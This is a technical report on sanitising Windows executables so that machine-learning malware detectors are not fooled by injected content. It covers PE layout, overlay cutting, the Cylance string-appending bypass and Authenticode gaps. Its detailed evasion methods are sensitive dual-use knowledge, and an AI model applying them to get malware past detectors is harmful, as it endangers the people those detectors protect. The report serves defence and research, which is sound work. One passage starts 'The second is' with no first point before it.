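# Sanitising adversarially modified executables: detecting and removing injected content by its traces in the file format

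## How a Windows executable is laid out and where content can be hidden in it

Portable Executable (PE) is the file format Windows uses for programs, including the .exe files that users start and the .dll libraries that programs share. Most Windows malware also uses this format. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites statistics from the security company Kaspersky, which detected about 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them PE files.

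Antivirus products usually examine a file in stages, and *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical order. The product first compares the file with byte patterns from known malware, which takes hundredths of a second. A static detector, which is a machine-learning model that judges the file without running it, then classifies it in a fraction of a second. If the detector is undecided, the product runs the file in an isolated environment, which often takes several seconds. An attacker who gets the detector to confidently classify a file as harmless avoids this trial run.

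Attackers get that verdict by altering a malicious program until the detector misjudges it, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The result is an adversarial executable, which *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) calls an "adversarial EXEmple". Many of these alterations leave the program's code unchanged and add content to parts of the file that Windows does not use. The added content leaves traces in the file's structure. A defender who knows the format can look for these traces, or can remove the content before the detector examines the file. A program that removes such content is called a sanitiser. How much it can safely remove depends on which bytes Windows needs.

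### From the first byte to the last

The loader is the part of Windows that reads a program file and sets it up in memory. It follows pointers and sizes through a series of headers and copies into memory only the parts of the file that those headers describe.

The table shows a small 32-bit program invented for illustration. Positions start at zero, and the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, the notation most tools for PE files print.

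| Position | In decimal | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 | 0–63 | DOS header |
| 0x0040 | 64–239 | DOS stub |
| 0x00F0 | 240–263 | PE signature and PE header |
| 0x0108 | 264–487 | Optional header |
| 0x01E8 | 488–607 | Section table, three entries |
| 0x0260 | 608–1,023 | Filler |
| 0x0400 | 1,024–37,375 | .text section |
| 0x9200 | 37,376–38,911 | .data section |
| 0x9800 | 38,912–43,007 | .rsrc section |
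| 0xA800 | 43,008 onwards | Overlay, if there is one |

Every PE file opens with a header for MS-DOS, the system that preceded Windows. The header is 64 bytes long according to OSDev Wiki, a reference site for people who write operating systems. The stub follows, a tiny DOS program that prints a message saying the file cannot run in DOS mode. Demetrio and colleagues explain that Windows needs only the letters MZ in the first two bytes and a four-byte number at position 0x3C that gives the position of the PE header, and the loader skips the rest. If either is wrong, Windows treats the file as corrupt. In the example the number is 0xF0, so the PE header starts at byte 240, but the value varies between files. The standard header and stub together take up 128 bytes, but OSDev Wiki warns against tools that always expect the PE header at that point, since developers can substitute their own stub.

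Microsoft's specification of the format (2017) describes the remaining parts. The letters PE and two zero bytes are at 0xF0. The next twenty bytes give, among other things, the processor type, the number of sections, the file's date and the length of the optional header. The loader needs that length to find the section table, because no pointer leads to the table and it starts where the optional header ends.

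Every finished program has an optional header; only the intermediate files that a compiler produces can omit it. The header holds the address of the first instruction to run and several sizes that the loader relies on. It ends with the data directories, which give the addresses and lengths of tables that Windows uses. One such table, the import table, lists the functions that the program uses from libraries. With sixteen directories, the example's optional header is 224 bytes long.

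Work on hidden content often refers to two fields of the optional header, FileAlignment and SizeOfHeaders. Each section's data must start at a multiple of FileAlignment, and its length must also be a multiple of it. The default is 512 bytes (0x200), which the example uses. SizeOfHeaders is the combined length of all the headers, rounded up to a multiple of FileAlignment. The example's headers end at byte 608, so SizeOfHeaders is 1,024 (0x400), and the 416 bytes in between are filler.

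The section table has one 40-byte entry for each section, a named block of code or data. Each entry holds the section's name of up to eight characters, its position and size in the file, and its address and size in memory. It also holds flags that determine, for instance, whether the processor may run the section as code. By convention, .text contains code, .data contains variables, and .rsrc contains resources such as icons and menus. The names are only labels, and Microsoft tells programmers not to rely on them to find a table.

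The two sizes in an entry rarely match, because only the size in the file follows the alignment rule. The example's .text section takes up 0x8E00 bytes (36,352) in the file and 0x8C50 (35,920) in memory. The 432-byte difference is slack space, which the compiler fills with zeros. The .data section has 96 bytes of slack (0x600 in the file, 0x5A0 in memory) and .rsrc has 128 (0x1000 and 0xF80), which brings the file's total to 656. Windows maps memory in whole pages, so some of these bytes can be loaded into memory along with the code, but an ordinary program has no instruction that reads them.

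The original example file ends with the data of its last section, at byte 43,008. Other files continue past their last section with debugging information or a digital signature. Everything after the last section's data is called the overlay, and the loader does not map it into memory. Microsoft makes this explicit for the certificates in a digital signature, whose directory entry holds a position in the file, while the other entries hold memory addresses. A program can still open its own file on disk and read the overlay, as many installers do.

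### Six places for extra content

Demetrio and colleagues catalogue six places where an attacker can change or add content without stopping the program from running, and give the format rule each depends on. The example file shows the traces each change leaves.

The loader does not check the values in some header fields, such as the section names and the date. For most programs, it also does not check the checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. Windows verifies the checksum only for drivers, libraries that load at boot and libraries that load into critical Windows processes. In the example, the three names, the date and the checksum take up only 32 bytes, but many detectors use these values as direct evidence, so a small change can matter. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) won the defenders' half of an evasion contest organised by Microsoft. In *Against All Odds*, they report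 that they left header measurements out of their detector after preliminary tests showed how easily an attacker can manipulate them.

The DOS header and stub offer more space. Every byte before the PE header is free except the letters MZ and the pointer, which in the example leaves 58 bytes before the pointer and 176 after it. An attacker who needs more than these 234 bytes can enlarge the area. If it grows by 512 bytes, the pointer at 0x3C becomes 0x2F0, SizeOfHeaders becomes 0x600, every section starts 512 bytes later, and the file ends at byte 43,520. These values are all consistent, so a check for broken pointers finds nothing. The only anomaly is the PE header's position at 0x2F0, well beyond where a standard stub would put it.

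Shifting the sections gives a similar amount of space but leaves a different trace. Only the section entries change, so that .text begins at 0x600 instead of 0x400, while SizeOfHeaders is still 0x400. The 512 bytes in between belong to neither the headers nor any section. The gap must be a multiple of FileAlignment, and Demetrio and colleagues note that the same method could also open gaps between later sections. Evasion seldom requires much space. In their experiments, enlarging the DOS header and shifting the sections produced working malware that evaded most of the classifiers while changing roughly 2% of the input bytes.

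An attacker can write to slack space without changing any header. In the example, overwriting the 656 zeros leaves every size and position as it was. But the space is fixed and small, so the method suits only detectors whose output can be changed by a few hundred bytes.

An attacker can add a new section. Its entry in the section table takes 40 bytes, and the filler after the example's table has room for ten such entries. A fourth section with 0x1000 bytes of data would run from 0xA800 to 0xB800, and the section count in the PE header would rise from three to four. Attackers often fill added sections with content from harmless programs. The loader cannot distinguish an added section from an original one, so it maps both into memory.

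The last place to hide content is the overlay, which is the easiest for an attacker to use. The attacker can append any bytes from position 43,008 onwards without changing the headers, so the only sign of the addition is that the file is long enough to continue past the end of its sections.

The loader maps some of these places into memory, although it is often said to "ignore" content in all of them. It leaves out overlays and gaps between sections, but maps new sections and, because it maps the headers too, an enlarged DOS header. The program doesn't use the content added there. A sanitiser can recognise unmapped content from the headers alone. To recognise unused content in a mapped section, it would have to establish that no instruction ever refers to it, which requires understanding the program's code.

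### Why detectors measure bytes that Windows does not use

Static detectors could in principle look only at what the loader uses. The best-known research detectors do not, partly by deliberate choice.

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built MalConv, a neural network that is given no information about the file format. It reads a file as a string of up to about two million bytes. It first turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers, because a byte with the value 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. Then 128 filters, each responding to patterns learned in training, pass over the string in windows of 500 bytes. For each filter, a step called max-pooling keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the file and discards its position. The last layers calculate a score from the resulting 128 numbers.

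Raff and colleagues did this partly because malware often breaks the rules of the format, which makes it laborious to parse. The parts of a PE file can also appear in almost any order, so a detector should not depend on their position. Networks they trained on separate chunks of files often did poorly on new data, with test accuracies of 65 to 80%. Much of any program is standard code that doesn't indicate whether the program is malicious. A network that processes the whole file can pick out the few bytes that do, even where someone has planted malicious code in an otherwise harmless program. After training on about two million files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (which weights malicious and harmless files equally) of 94.0% on test files from public sources and 90.9% on files from an antivirus company.

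The design that can detect a little malicious code among harmless bytes also lets harmless bytes added to malicious code affect the score. The example file fills 86 windows and eight bytes of an 87th. Anything an attacker appends fills further windows, which the network treats the same way as those containing the program's own code. If an appended window produces a stronger response in some filter, it replaces the code's response. Some patterns count towards "harmless", so the attacker can lower the score without changing the malicious part. Demetrio and colleagues repeat the same explanation from earlier work, that the position of the added bytes is irrelevant as long as their responses overwhelm those of the real program. They also tested a network whose layers preserve information about position, and only the attacks that shift content worked well against it.

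The headers also strongly influence MalConv's decisions. Raff and colleagues traced which regions of 224 test files had produced the decisive responses and found that 58 to 61% of them lay in the PE header. They considered this an improvement because an older method, applied to the same data, had drawn almost all its information from the header. However, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, a 2019 analysis of MalConv, concludes that the network focuses on the wrong parts of a program.

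Later networks still read a file's raw bytes. MalConv2 raised the limit on file size from 2 MB to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024). The higher limit also gives an attacker more room to append content. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) replaces the filters with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

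The second common kind of detector works from a list of measurements. The 2018 version of the EMBER features consists of 2,381 numbers calculated for each file, and researchers chose by hand what to measure. A gradient-boosted decision tree model turns these numbers into a score by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Quiring and colleagues divide the features into two kinds. Parsed features come from reading the file's structure and cover the headers, the sections, and the imported and exported functions. Format-agnostic features, which include a histogram of byte values and statistics about readable text, need no parsing.

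Hidden content affects both the parsed and the format-agnostic features. A new section or a false date changes the parsed features, while the format-agnostic ones are computed from the entire file, including the overlay and slack. Suppose that zeros make up 30% of the example's bytes, and an attacker appends another 43,008 bytes that contain none. The share of zeros falls to 15%, although the program in memory is unchanged. Quiring and colleagues mention that adding many text strings from one harmless Windows file can be enough to get malware past the standard EMBER model.

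The semantic gap is the difference between the bytes that a detector measures and the bytes that the loader uses. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, used the term earlier for differences between how a malware scanner and the destination computer process a file. They presented this as one case of a familiar class of attacks, in which a security monitor and the system it protects have different views of the same object. Each of 36 antivirus scanners missed simple, well-known viruses when they were disguised with some of the paper's 45 exploits. For PE files, changing values in the DOS header was enough to mislead one or two of the scanners.

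Those scanners misread the file. The gap that Quiring and colleagues describe can exist even when the file is read correctly. EMBER's software can find the end of the last section and still count the bytes after it, known as the overlay. A detector that knows where the overlay begins could leave it out, but it would then have to parse the file exactly as Windows does, which brings back the risk of misreading it.

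### Stripping, flagging and the condition for exact protection

Defenders can act on the semantic gap by stripping or flagging. Stripping removes or resets suspect content before the file reaches the detector. A sanitiser might cut the example file off at byte 43,008, write zeros into its slack and set its date to a fixed value. Flagging leaves the file as it is and treats an anomaly in its structure as evidence of tampering. For example, the system built by Quiring and colleagues classifies a file as malware if its slack scanner finds anything other than zeros between sections.

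Flagging suits cases where removal might destroy something the program needs. But harmless files are often irregular too. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of PE files in circulation deviate from the specification in some way. A defender therefore has to pick anomalies that are rare in ordinary software and accept some false alarms. An attacker can also look for changes that set off none of the flags.

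Stripping can offer something stronger. Let *x* be a program file, *S* a sanitiser and *M* a class of changes, for example "append any bytes after the last section". The sanitiser gives exact protection against the class if, for every file *x* and every change *m* in *M*,

S(m(x)) = S(x).

Let *f* be any detector that receives only the sanitiser's output. Its input is the same for the original file x and the modified file m(x), so f(S(m(x))) = f(S(x)).

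This holds whether the classifier *f* is MalConv, a model trained on EMBER features or something not yet invented, even if the attacker knows all its parameters. Repeating the change does not help the attacker either, because the sanitised file stays the same after each step.

Cutting off the overlay meets the condition for appended bytes. Whatever an attacker appends to the example file, the output is its first 43,008 bytes. A more cautious rule that cuts only overlays above a certain size doesn't meet the condition, because a small addition stays in the file. The outputs for the original and modified files then differ, and the detector may react to the difference. The guarantee also no longer holds if the detector receives the original file's length separately.

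A sanitiser must produce the same output from the original and modified versions of a file, but that output need not match the original. For example, after an attacker enlarges the DOS header, nothing in the file reliably records that the PE header was originally at 0xF0. The sanitiser can still make the two versions match by moving the PE header to one fixed position in every file, modified or not.

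*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea in general form. It links two inputs when a permitted change turns one into the other, and groups all inputs connected by such links, directly or through other inputs. A classifier is robust exactly when it gives the same answer for every input in the same group. The paper's method, normalize-and-predict, replaces every input with one fixed member of its group, both in training and in use. Training on the replaced inputs matters because a detector trained only on untreated files may do badly on stripped ones. In tests on identifying who wrote a piece of source code, the method improved accuracy under attack by more than 70% over undefended models. This result is weak evidence about accuracy on PE files, but the robustness condition applies to any kind of input.

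The condition does not cover changes outside the class. If the attacker adds a section to the example instead of an overlay, the end of the last section moves from 43,008 to 47,104, and a sanitiser that cuts there keeps every added byte. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) lists changes that do not use empty space, including adding entries to the import table, which makes the loader fetch more functions, and rewriting the program's own instructions. For such changes, a sanitiser would need a standard form for working code, which is far harder to define than one for filler.

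The second is the information that stripping removes from ordinary files. A sanitiser that replaced every file with the same blank file would satisfy the condition, but the detector behind it would be useless, as Wang and colleagues point out for constant normalisers in general. Useful sanitisers remove less, but they lose information in the same way. Whenever a malicious and a harmless file come out of the sanitiser identical, every detector must misjudge one of them. The best it can do is choose the label that is more common among all the files with that output. Each further change that a sanitiser neutralises can merge groups of files that used to be separate, so in theory the best achievable accuracy either stays the same or falls.

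Two installers, for example, may share the same unpacking program and differ only in the overlay, which contains a text editor in one and malware in the other. A sanitiser that cuts both files at the end of the last section removes the overlays, leaving identical files that no detector can tell apart.

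## Data after the last section: finding, measuring and removing overlays

A sanitiser that removes overlays first has to find where they start. No header field gives this position, but the section table contains enough information to calculate it. Each entry gives the section's position in the file in a field called PointerToRawData, and its size there in one called SizeOfRawData. Adding the two gives the position just after the section. The overlay starts at the largest sum in the table:

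overlay start = max (PointerToRawData + SizeOfRawData), over all sections.

In the example file, the sums are 37,376 for .text, 38,912 for .data and 43,008 for .rsrc. If an attacker appends 100,000 bytes, the headers stay the same, so the overlay starts at 43,008 and the file grows to 143,008 bytes. The overlay share (overlay length divided by file length) is 100,000 / 143,008, or 0.70.

*Managing PE Files With Overlays* (Mertens, 2024) includes a short script that calculates the overlay's start from the last entry in the table instead of the largest sum. This works when the last entry also describes the last data in the file, as it did for the malware Mertens was examining. If the example's table listed .rsrc before .data, the script would cut the file at 38,912 and delete the program's resources. The error is worse if the last section holds only variables without starting values, because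 both fields in the sum are then zero, according to Microsoft's reference page *IMAGE_SECTION_HEADER*. The script would calculate an overlay start of zero, treat the whole file as overlay and write an empty file.

One parser, whose source code can be browsed on Searchfox, also rounds each section's position down to a multiple of 512 before adding the size. This makes no difference in the example, where every section already starts at a multiple of 512.

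### Flagging, cutting and truncating

Once a defender knows where the overlay starts and what share of the file it takes up, the mildest response is to flag files with a high share. PEberus, a defence described in a later section, includes such a check. Ling and colleagues reason that a very high ratio usually indicates that someone has appended bytes. Flagging doesn't remove those bytes, so any detector that runs afterwards still receives them. The rule also allows longer overlays in larger programs. If the headers and sections take up *P* bytes and the threshold is *t*, an overlay stays below the threshold as long as it is shorter than *tP* / (1 − *t*). With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 43,008 bytes for the example and five million for a five-megabyte program.

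Cutting the file at the calculated end gives exact protection against appended bytes, but the detector loses everything the program keeps in its overlay. Mertens warns that this can include data the malware needs when it runs, such as its configuration or further code. The cut also relies on the loader not mapping overlays into memory, but ReversingLabs found that Windows does map them for some very small files.

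A stricter sanitiser can truncate the last section at its virtual size, which is its size in memory according to the section table. The .rsrc section takes up 4,096 bytes in the file but only 3,968 in memory, so the copy would end at byte 42,880. This removes the section's 128 bytes of slack along with the overlay. However, the section table still gives a length of 4,096 bytes in the file, so a strict parser may reject the copy as too short. Overwriting the 128 bytes with zeros instead of cutting them removes the same content without this problem.

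The virtual size can also be larger than the size in the file, in which case Windows fills the rest of the section's memory with zeros. If the last section has 1,536 bytes in the file and 12,288 in memory, a sanitiser that adds the virtual size to the section's position would leave up to 10,752 appended bytes in place. The sanitiser has to use the smaller of the two sizes.

Cutting the file at the calculated end is the better default for a detector's input, because it removes every appended byte and leaves a well-formed file. It fails if the attacker also edits the section table so that the appended data counts as part of a section, a method discussed later in this report.

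### Ordinary programs with overlays

Many harmless programs have overlays, and some consist mostly of overlay. Installers built with NSIS, a widely used tool, are one example. According to docs.rs' *nsis 0.1.2*, the documentation of a library that reads such installers, NSIS places all the installation data after the last section. The sections contain only the program that unpacks it. If that program is 50,000 bytes long and the application it installs is five megabytes, the overlay share is 0.99, higher than in the example with 100,000 appended bytes. Self-extracting archives work in a similar way.

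Compiled scripts in AutoIt, a scripting language for automating Windows, are a harder case. According to a comment in code published on the AutoIt site, they carry the script in an overlay, at least up to version 3.3.8.1, while the sections hold the interpreter that runs it. Removing the overlay can therefore make a harmless compiled script and a malicious one identical, like the two installers in the previous section.

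Digital signatures are another common reason for data after the last section. Trail of Bits' *Verifying Windows binaries, without Windows* (2020) points out that Microsoft's tools consistently put the certificate table, which contains the signature, after all the sections.

Tools differ in whether they count signatures as overlay. The Python library pefile, which Mertens's script uses, treated signatures and debugging symbol tables as overlay data, so a contributor proposed a change on GitHub that would make the calculated overlay start after them. An analyst looking for unexplained data may prefer that definition, but it is risky for a sanitiser because an attacker can edit the header field that gives the size of the certificate table.

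A defender therefore cannot choose a threshold for the overlay share from the format alone. High shares will be common at a company whose staff often download installers, but may be almost absent on a server that runs a fixed set of programs. A threshold based on shares measured in the software people use is more useful than a general rule.

### What a signature covers

A signature might help separate legitimate overlays from injected ones. Authenticode, Microsoft's system for signing programs, lets Windows check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since it was signed. The signing tool computes a hash, a short value that changes if any of the bytes it was computed from change. It signs the hash with the publisher's private key and stores the result in the certificate table. Windows later computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one.

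The hash has to omit the bytes that signing changes: the four-byte checksum, the eight-byte directory entry that gives the certificate table's position and size, and the table itself. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the hash also omits the overlay. An appendix to Microsoft's 2017 format specification states that the hash omits the area past the last section because that area often contains debugging information that can be removed without harming the program.

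The step-by-step procedure quoted in the comments of a parser on Searchfox leads to the opposite result. After hashing the headers and the sections, the parser compares the number of bytes so far with the length of the file. It then adds whatever is left, apart from the certificate table. Suppose a publisher ships the example program with an overlay of 100,000 bytes and then signs it, which adds a certificate table of 6,272 bytes. The file is 149,280 bytes long. The headers and sections account for 43,008 bytes, so the remainder is

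149,280 − 6,272 − 43,008 = 100,000 bytes,

which is exactly the overlay.

Real files support the procedure over the appendix. *Microsoft Authenticode Signature Verification*, from the developer documentation of the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, lists a signed program whose signature covers data outside every section. It also warns that the documented steps give wrong results when sections overlap each other or the PE header.

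A valid signature therefore covers an overlay that was in place when the publisher signed the file. Bytes appended later come after the certificate table. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013), a security update announcement, explains that Windows reports an invalid signature if anything follows the table. But a valid signature identifies only the signer, and Microsoft notes that it does not guarantee that the software is safe. Malware authors who have a certificate can append content before signing.

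Cutting a signed file breaks the signature. If a sanitiser cuts the 149,280-byte file at byte 43,008, it also removes the certificate table and leaves the table's directory entry pointing past the end of the file. If it removes only the 100,000 bytes and moves the table up, the file's hash no longer matches the signed one. The sanitiser can clear the directory entry so that the file is at least a consistent unsigned program.

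### Unsigned data inside the signature

The hash omits the certificate table, so content can be hidden there. The table stores the signature inside a structure with its own length field, and that length can be greater than the signature needs. Didier Stevens (2013) found that the structure in the installer for Google's Chrome browser was 6,272 bytes long, while the signature was 6,079. Most of the difference was 181 bytes of extra data, apparently installation options. Three other products' installers also had configuration or licence data there.

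The publishers put personalised data in a part of the file that the hash does not cover so that they could sign the file once and change the data afterwards. Microsoft's *Caveats for Authenticode Code Signing*, a 2014 article by Eric Lawrence, describes services that want each customer to download a personalised installer, for example one that joins a particular meeting. Signing a new file for every download takes computing power and requires careful protection of the signing key.

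Some installers read a web address from this space, downloaded a program from it and ran the program without checking it. Attackers changed the address, and the signature remained valid. The developer had enlarged the certificate table to cover the added data, so the table was still the last thing in the file and passed Microsoft's test. The vulnerability is CVE-2013-3900.

Microsoft responded with a stricter check that rejects a signature if any non-zero byte follows it inside the table. Microsoft (2013) planned to turn the check on for everyone in June 2014, then postponed it to August. In July 2014 the company dropped the plan because the impact on existing software could be high. The check is still optional, according to GCVE's vulnerability database entry *WinVerifyTrust Signature Validation Vulnerability* (2013, updated October 2026). Since January 2022, the US cybersecurity agency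 CISA has listed the flaw as exploited.

Turning the check on blocks only some of the places where unsigned data can sit. Lawrence found that Dropbox's installer carried about a kilobyte of unsigned data in an optional field within the signature, and Windows accepted it even with the check enabled. Microsoft's *Understanding PE Signatures* adds that Windows does not examine a program's padding when the signature is in a separate catalogue file.

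Exempting signed files would therefore weaken a sanitiser, because keeping the certificate table when the signature is valid would also keep up to several kilobytes of unsigned content. Cutting at the end of the last section removes the table, the padding and the optional fields together. The product can check the signature on the original file first and use the result separately.

### Working on a copy

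Sanitising a copy of the file avoids much of the damage from cutting. The antivirus product cuts the copy and passes it to the detector. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the user runs the original, with its overlay and signature intact. Delivering the cut version instead would leave NSIS installers without the files they install. It would also make signed programs unsigned, and some companies' computers block unsigned programs.

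The detector still receives no information about the overlay. The product can examine the overlay separately, and *Extracting The Overlay Of A PE File* (Stevens, 2022) shows how to save one for analysis with existing tools. If the product averages the two results, an attacker can lower the score by appending harmless data. For example, if a detector gives the program itself a malware score of 0.9 and the overlay a score of 0.1, the average is 0.5, whereas taking the higher score keeps the result at 0.9.

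Taking the higher score protects less well when the malicious part is in the overlay. An attacker can then lower the overlay's score by adding harmless bytes to it, while the program in the sections is an ordinary unpacker or interpreter. Running the file in an isolated environment is a better test for such programs, because they have to read the malicious part to use it.

### Files inflated with zeros

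Some attackers append data to keep a file from being scanned. Many security tools skip very large files to save time, so they may not scan a program of several hundred megabytes. Attackers usually append zeros because the file then compresses enough to send by email.

Mertens describes an example from September 2024. An archive named as a payment confirmation was 1,167,212 bytes and contained a program of 750,000,000 bytes. The program's last section ended at byte 590,848, so the overlay was 749,409,152 bytes, or 99.9% of the file. Mertens removed the overlay, and the remaining program, now of ordinary size, turned out to be XWorm, a known malware family.

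Removing all trailing zeros would be simpler, but it can damage the program. Stevens (2023), in *Quick Tip For Artificially Inflated PE Files*, explains that the last section often ends with zeros of its own, which pad it to the required length and have to stay. In the XWorm file, the last section had 12 bytes of content in memory but took up 512 in the file, leaving 500 bytes of padding directly before the overlay. If that padding was zeros, as is normal, this method would have removed it too, leaving the file shorter than its section table specifies.

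Stevens's own tool, pecheck, reads the section table instead. On a program inflated to about a gigabyte, it reported a 953 MB overlay made up of one byte value repeated throughout, which was enough to conclude that the overlay held nothing useful. The tool then wrote a copy without the overlay but with the last section's padding still at the end. Debloat is another tool for shrinking inflated programs.

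Inflating a file works against an automatic sanitiser if the product applies its size limit before cutting off the filler. The section table is near the start of the file, so the sanitiser can calculate where the last section ends without reading the filler, make the cut, and then apply the limit. In the XWorm case, it would have had to copy less than 0.1% of the 750-megabyte file, leaving a 0.6-megabyte program to check against the limit.

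### The Cylance bypass

The best-known attack with appended data on a commercial detector dates from July 2019. It targeted CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning and came from Cylance, then part of BlackBerry. The security company Skylight Cyber found the weakness and described it in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

Skylight Cyber's researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it converted each program into about 7,000 measurements, from which a neural network calculated a score between −1,000 (malicious) and +1,000 (harmless). Many of the measurements depended on strings, the pieces of readable text in a file. The product searched a large database for each string, and every match changed some of the measurements, even if the program never used the string or the string was outside all the sections.

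The product also gave special treatment to a few dozen kinds of program, apparently to correct earlier mistakes. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept one of these, a popular online game, which would make the game's strings count strongly towards "harmless". They extracted about five megabytes of text from the game and appended it to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. This raised the file's score from −852 to 999.

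The researchers reduced the added data to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings that the product's database contained. They reported success with all ten programs on a list of the most common malware for May 2019. In a larger test, the product accepted 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%).

A threshold on the overlay share would have caught few of the larger files. Sixty kilobytes appended to a one-megabyte program make up less than 0.06 of the resulting file, a smaller share than the overlay in many signed or self-extracting programs. Cutting each file at the end of its last section before extracting strings would have removed all the added text in every case. The attackers would then have had to place the text inside the program's sections, which takes more work and leaves other traces.

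BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, saying it got round one component of the product in certain circumstances. To fix it, the company added checks to the parser to detect manipulated measurements and keep them from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when some measurements had a disproportionate influence, and removed the measurements that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry did not explain how the parser detected manipulation, so outsiders could not tell whether it located the overlay or looked for something else.

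The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of software flaws, was sceptical about how much the fix would prevent. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two success rates for the original attack, about 85% as reported from outside and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. CERT expected the patch to stop attacks using the particular strings that Skylight Cyber had used, but judged that the remaining measurements "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on successful attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more.

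BlackBerry then asked the testing company SE Labs to attack the updated product with the published technique and some additional ones. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 2019) reported that the product had detected every variation. This is good evidence about the original attack, but weak evidence about new ones because the announcement does not give the number of files or describe the additional techniques. The next day, Skylight Cyber wrote that its attack still worked on the home edition. It had no access to the business edition, the one BlackBerry said it had fixed.

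### CrowdStrike's training penalty

Another security company, CrowdStrike, tried in the same year to make the model itself ignore appended text. David Elkind's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019) was partly a response to an evasion contest at the DEF CON security conference. William Fleshman had won the contest that summer by appending text to malware or inserting text into it, and he evaded the contest's detectors every time.

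Elkind's method creates a twin of every training file by appending random text. The network processes both versions. Training normally reduces only the classification error, but here it also reduces the difference between the numbers that the network's inner layers compute for the two versions. If *h*(*x*) stands for these numbers for the original file and *h*(*x*′) for the twin, the quantity to minimise is

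classification error + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

The second term is zero when the network treats both files identically. The constant λ sets the weight of this term relative to classifying files correctly. If λ is too large, the network can reduce the penalty by responding less to differences between files in general, which lowers its accuracy.

Elkind tested the method on the 2017 version of the EMBER data, whose measurements include the size of the file and of its overlay. Values of λ around 0.01 and 0.001 worked well and improved the model on some measures of quality, while larger values made it worse. Elkind also took malware that the model detected and repeatedly tried to get it past the model with random text. Every version trained with the penalty detected more of the altered files than the ordinary model did.

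Random text is a mild test, though, because a network can learn to ignore random characters while still responding to strings like those Skylight Cyber chose, which the target model associated with harmless software. The penalty also only reduces the difference between the two versions on average, whereas cutting the overlay makes it exactly zero for any appended content. However, a network trained with the penalty still receives the overlay, so it can learn from the contents of an installer.

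Elkind expected the approach to extend to other additions, such as unused sections and imported functions that the program never calls. Elkind tried to test this by making the changes with LIEF, the library that EMBER uses to read programs. The test failed because LIEF could not parse some of the files it had written, so there were no measurements to train on.

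## Header values and filler bytes: comparing them with defaults and resetting them

Cutting off the overlay doesn't remove content that an attacker writes into the headers or the filler between sections. Some of these changes don't alter the file's length. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Ban, Kim and Cho, 2024) lists fifteen changes from earlier research on evasion. More than half of them affect the headers or filler, for example by making the checksum wrong, rewriting the DOS header or filling slack space.

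Defenders can find many such changes because most programs are built with one of a small number of linkers, which fill in the headers in predictable ways. A linker is the build tool that joins the compiled pieces of a program into one file.

### What linkers normally write

A sanitiser can keep a header field's value because the loader needs it, reset it to a constant because the loader ignores it, or check it against the rest of the file. Several fields need two of these treatments.

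| Field | Usual value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First two bytes | MZ | Keep |
| Rest of the DOS header, and the stub | Standard values and a short message | Reset |
| Pointer at 0x3C | Position of the PE header, a multiple of 8 | Keep and check |
| Rich header (explained below) | Record of the build tools, starting at 0x80 | Check, then reset |
| Date | Seconds since the start of 1970 | Check, then reset |
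| Linker version | Version of the tool that built the file | Check, then reset |
| FileAlignment | 512 | Keep and check |
| SectionAlignment | 4,096 | Keep and check |
| SizeOfHeaders | Length of all headers, rounded up | Keep and check |
| Checksum | Zero or the correct sum | Check, then reset |
| Number of data directories | 16 | Keep and check |
| Section names | .text, .data and so on | Reset |
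| Slack space | Zeros | Check, then reset |

SectionAlignment is the counterpart of FileAlignment for addresses in memory. Microsoft sets its default to the size of a memory page, which is 4,096 bytes on ordinary PCs, and requires it to be at least as large as FileAlignment. FileAlignment should be a power of two between 512 and 65,536, so a value of 600 would be an error, while 4,096 is unusual but allowed.

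Because the sanitiser works on a copy, a reset doesn't have to leave a program that runs, only one that the detector can parse.

### Sizes that have to agree

Some header values follow from others, so a checker can recalculate them. Let *p* be the position of the PE header, *h* the length of the optional header and *n* the number of sections. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, a reference page for programmers,

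SizeOfHeaders = p + 4 + 20 + h + 40n, rounded up to a multiple of FileAlignment.

The PE signature takes up 4 bytes, the PE header 20 and each section-table entry 40. In the example file, the sum is 240 + 4 + 20 + 224 + 120 = 608 bytes, which rounds up to 1,024.

The length of the optional header depends on the number of data directories, *d*:

h = 96 + 8d in a 32-bit program, or 112 + 8d in a 64-bit program.

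With sixteen directories, the example's header is 96 + 128 = 224 bytes long. If *h* were larger, no field would describe the extra bytes between the last directory and the section table. Microsoft warns that the number of directories isn't fixed, so the checker has to read *d* from the file.

In an ordinary file, the first section's data starts where the headers end. Infosec Institute's *Presenting the PE Header* describes SizeOfHeaders as being also the position of that data. Each later section normally starts where the one before it ends, so for neighbouring sections in the file,

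gap = next PointerToRawData − (PointerToRawData + SizeOfRawData) = 0.

This check detects the attack that shifts sections to make room, which leaves a first gap of 512 bytes in the example.

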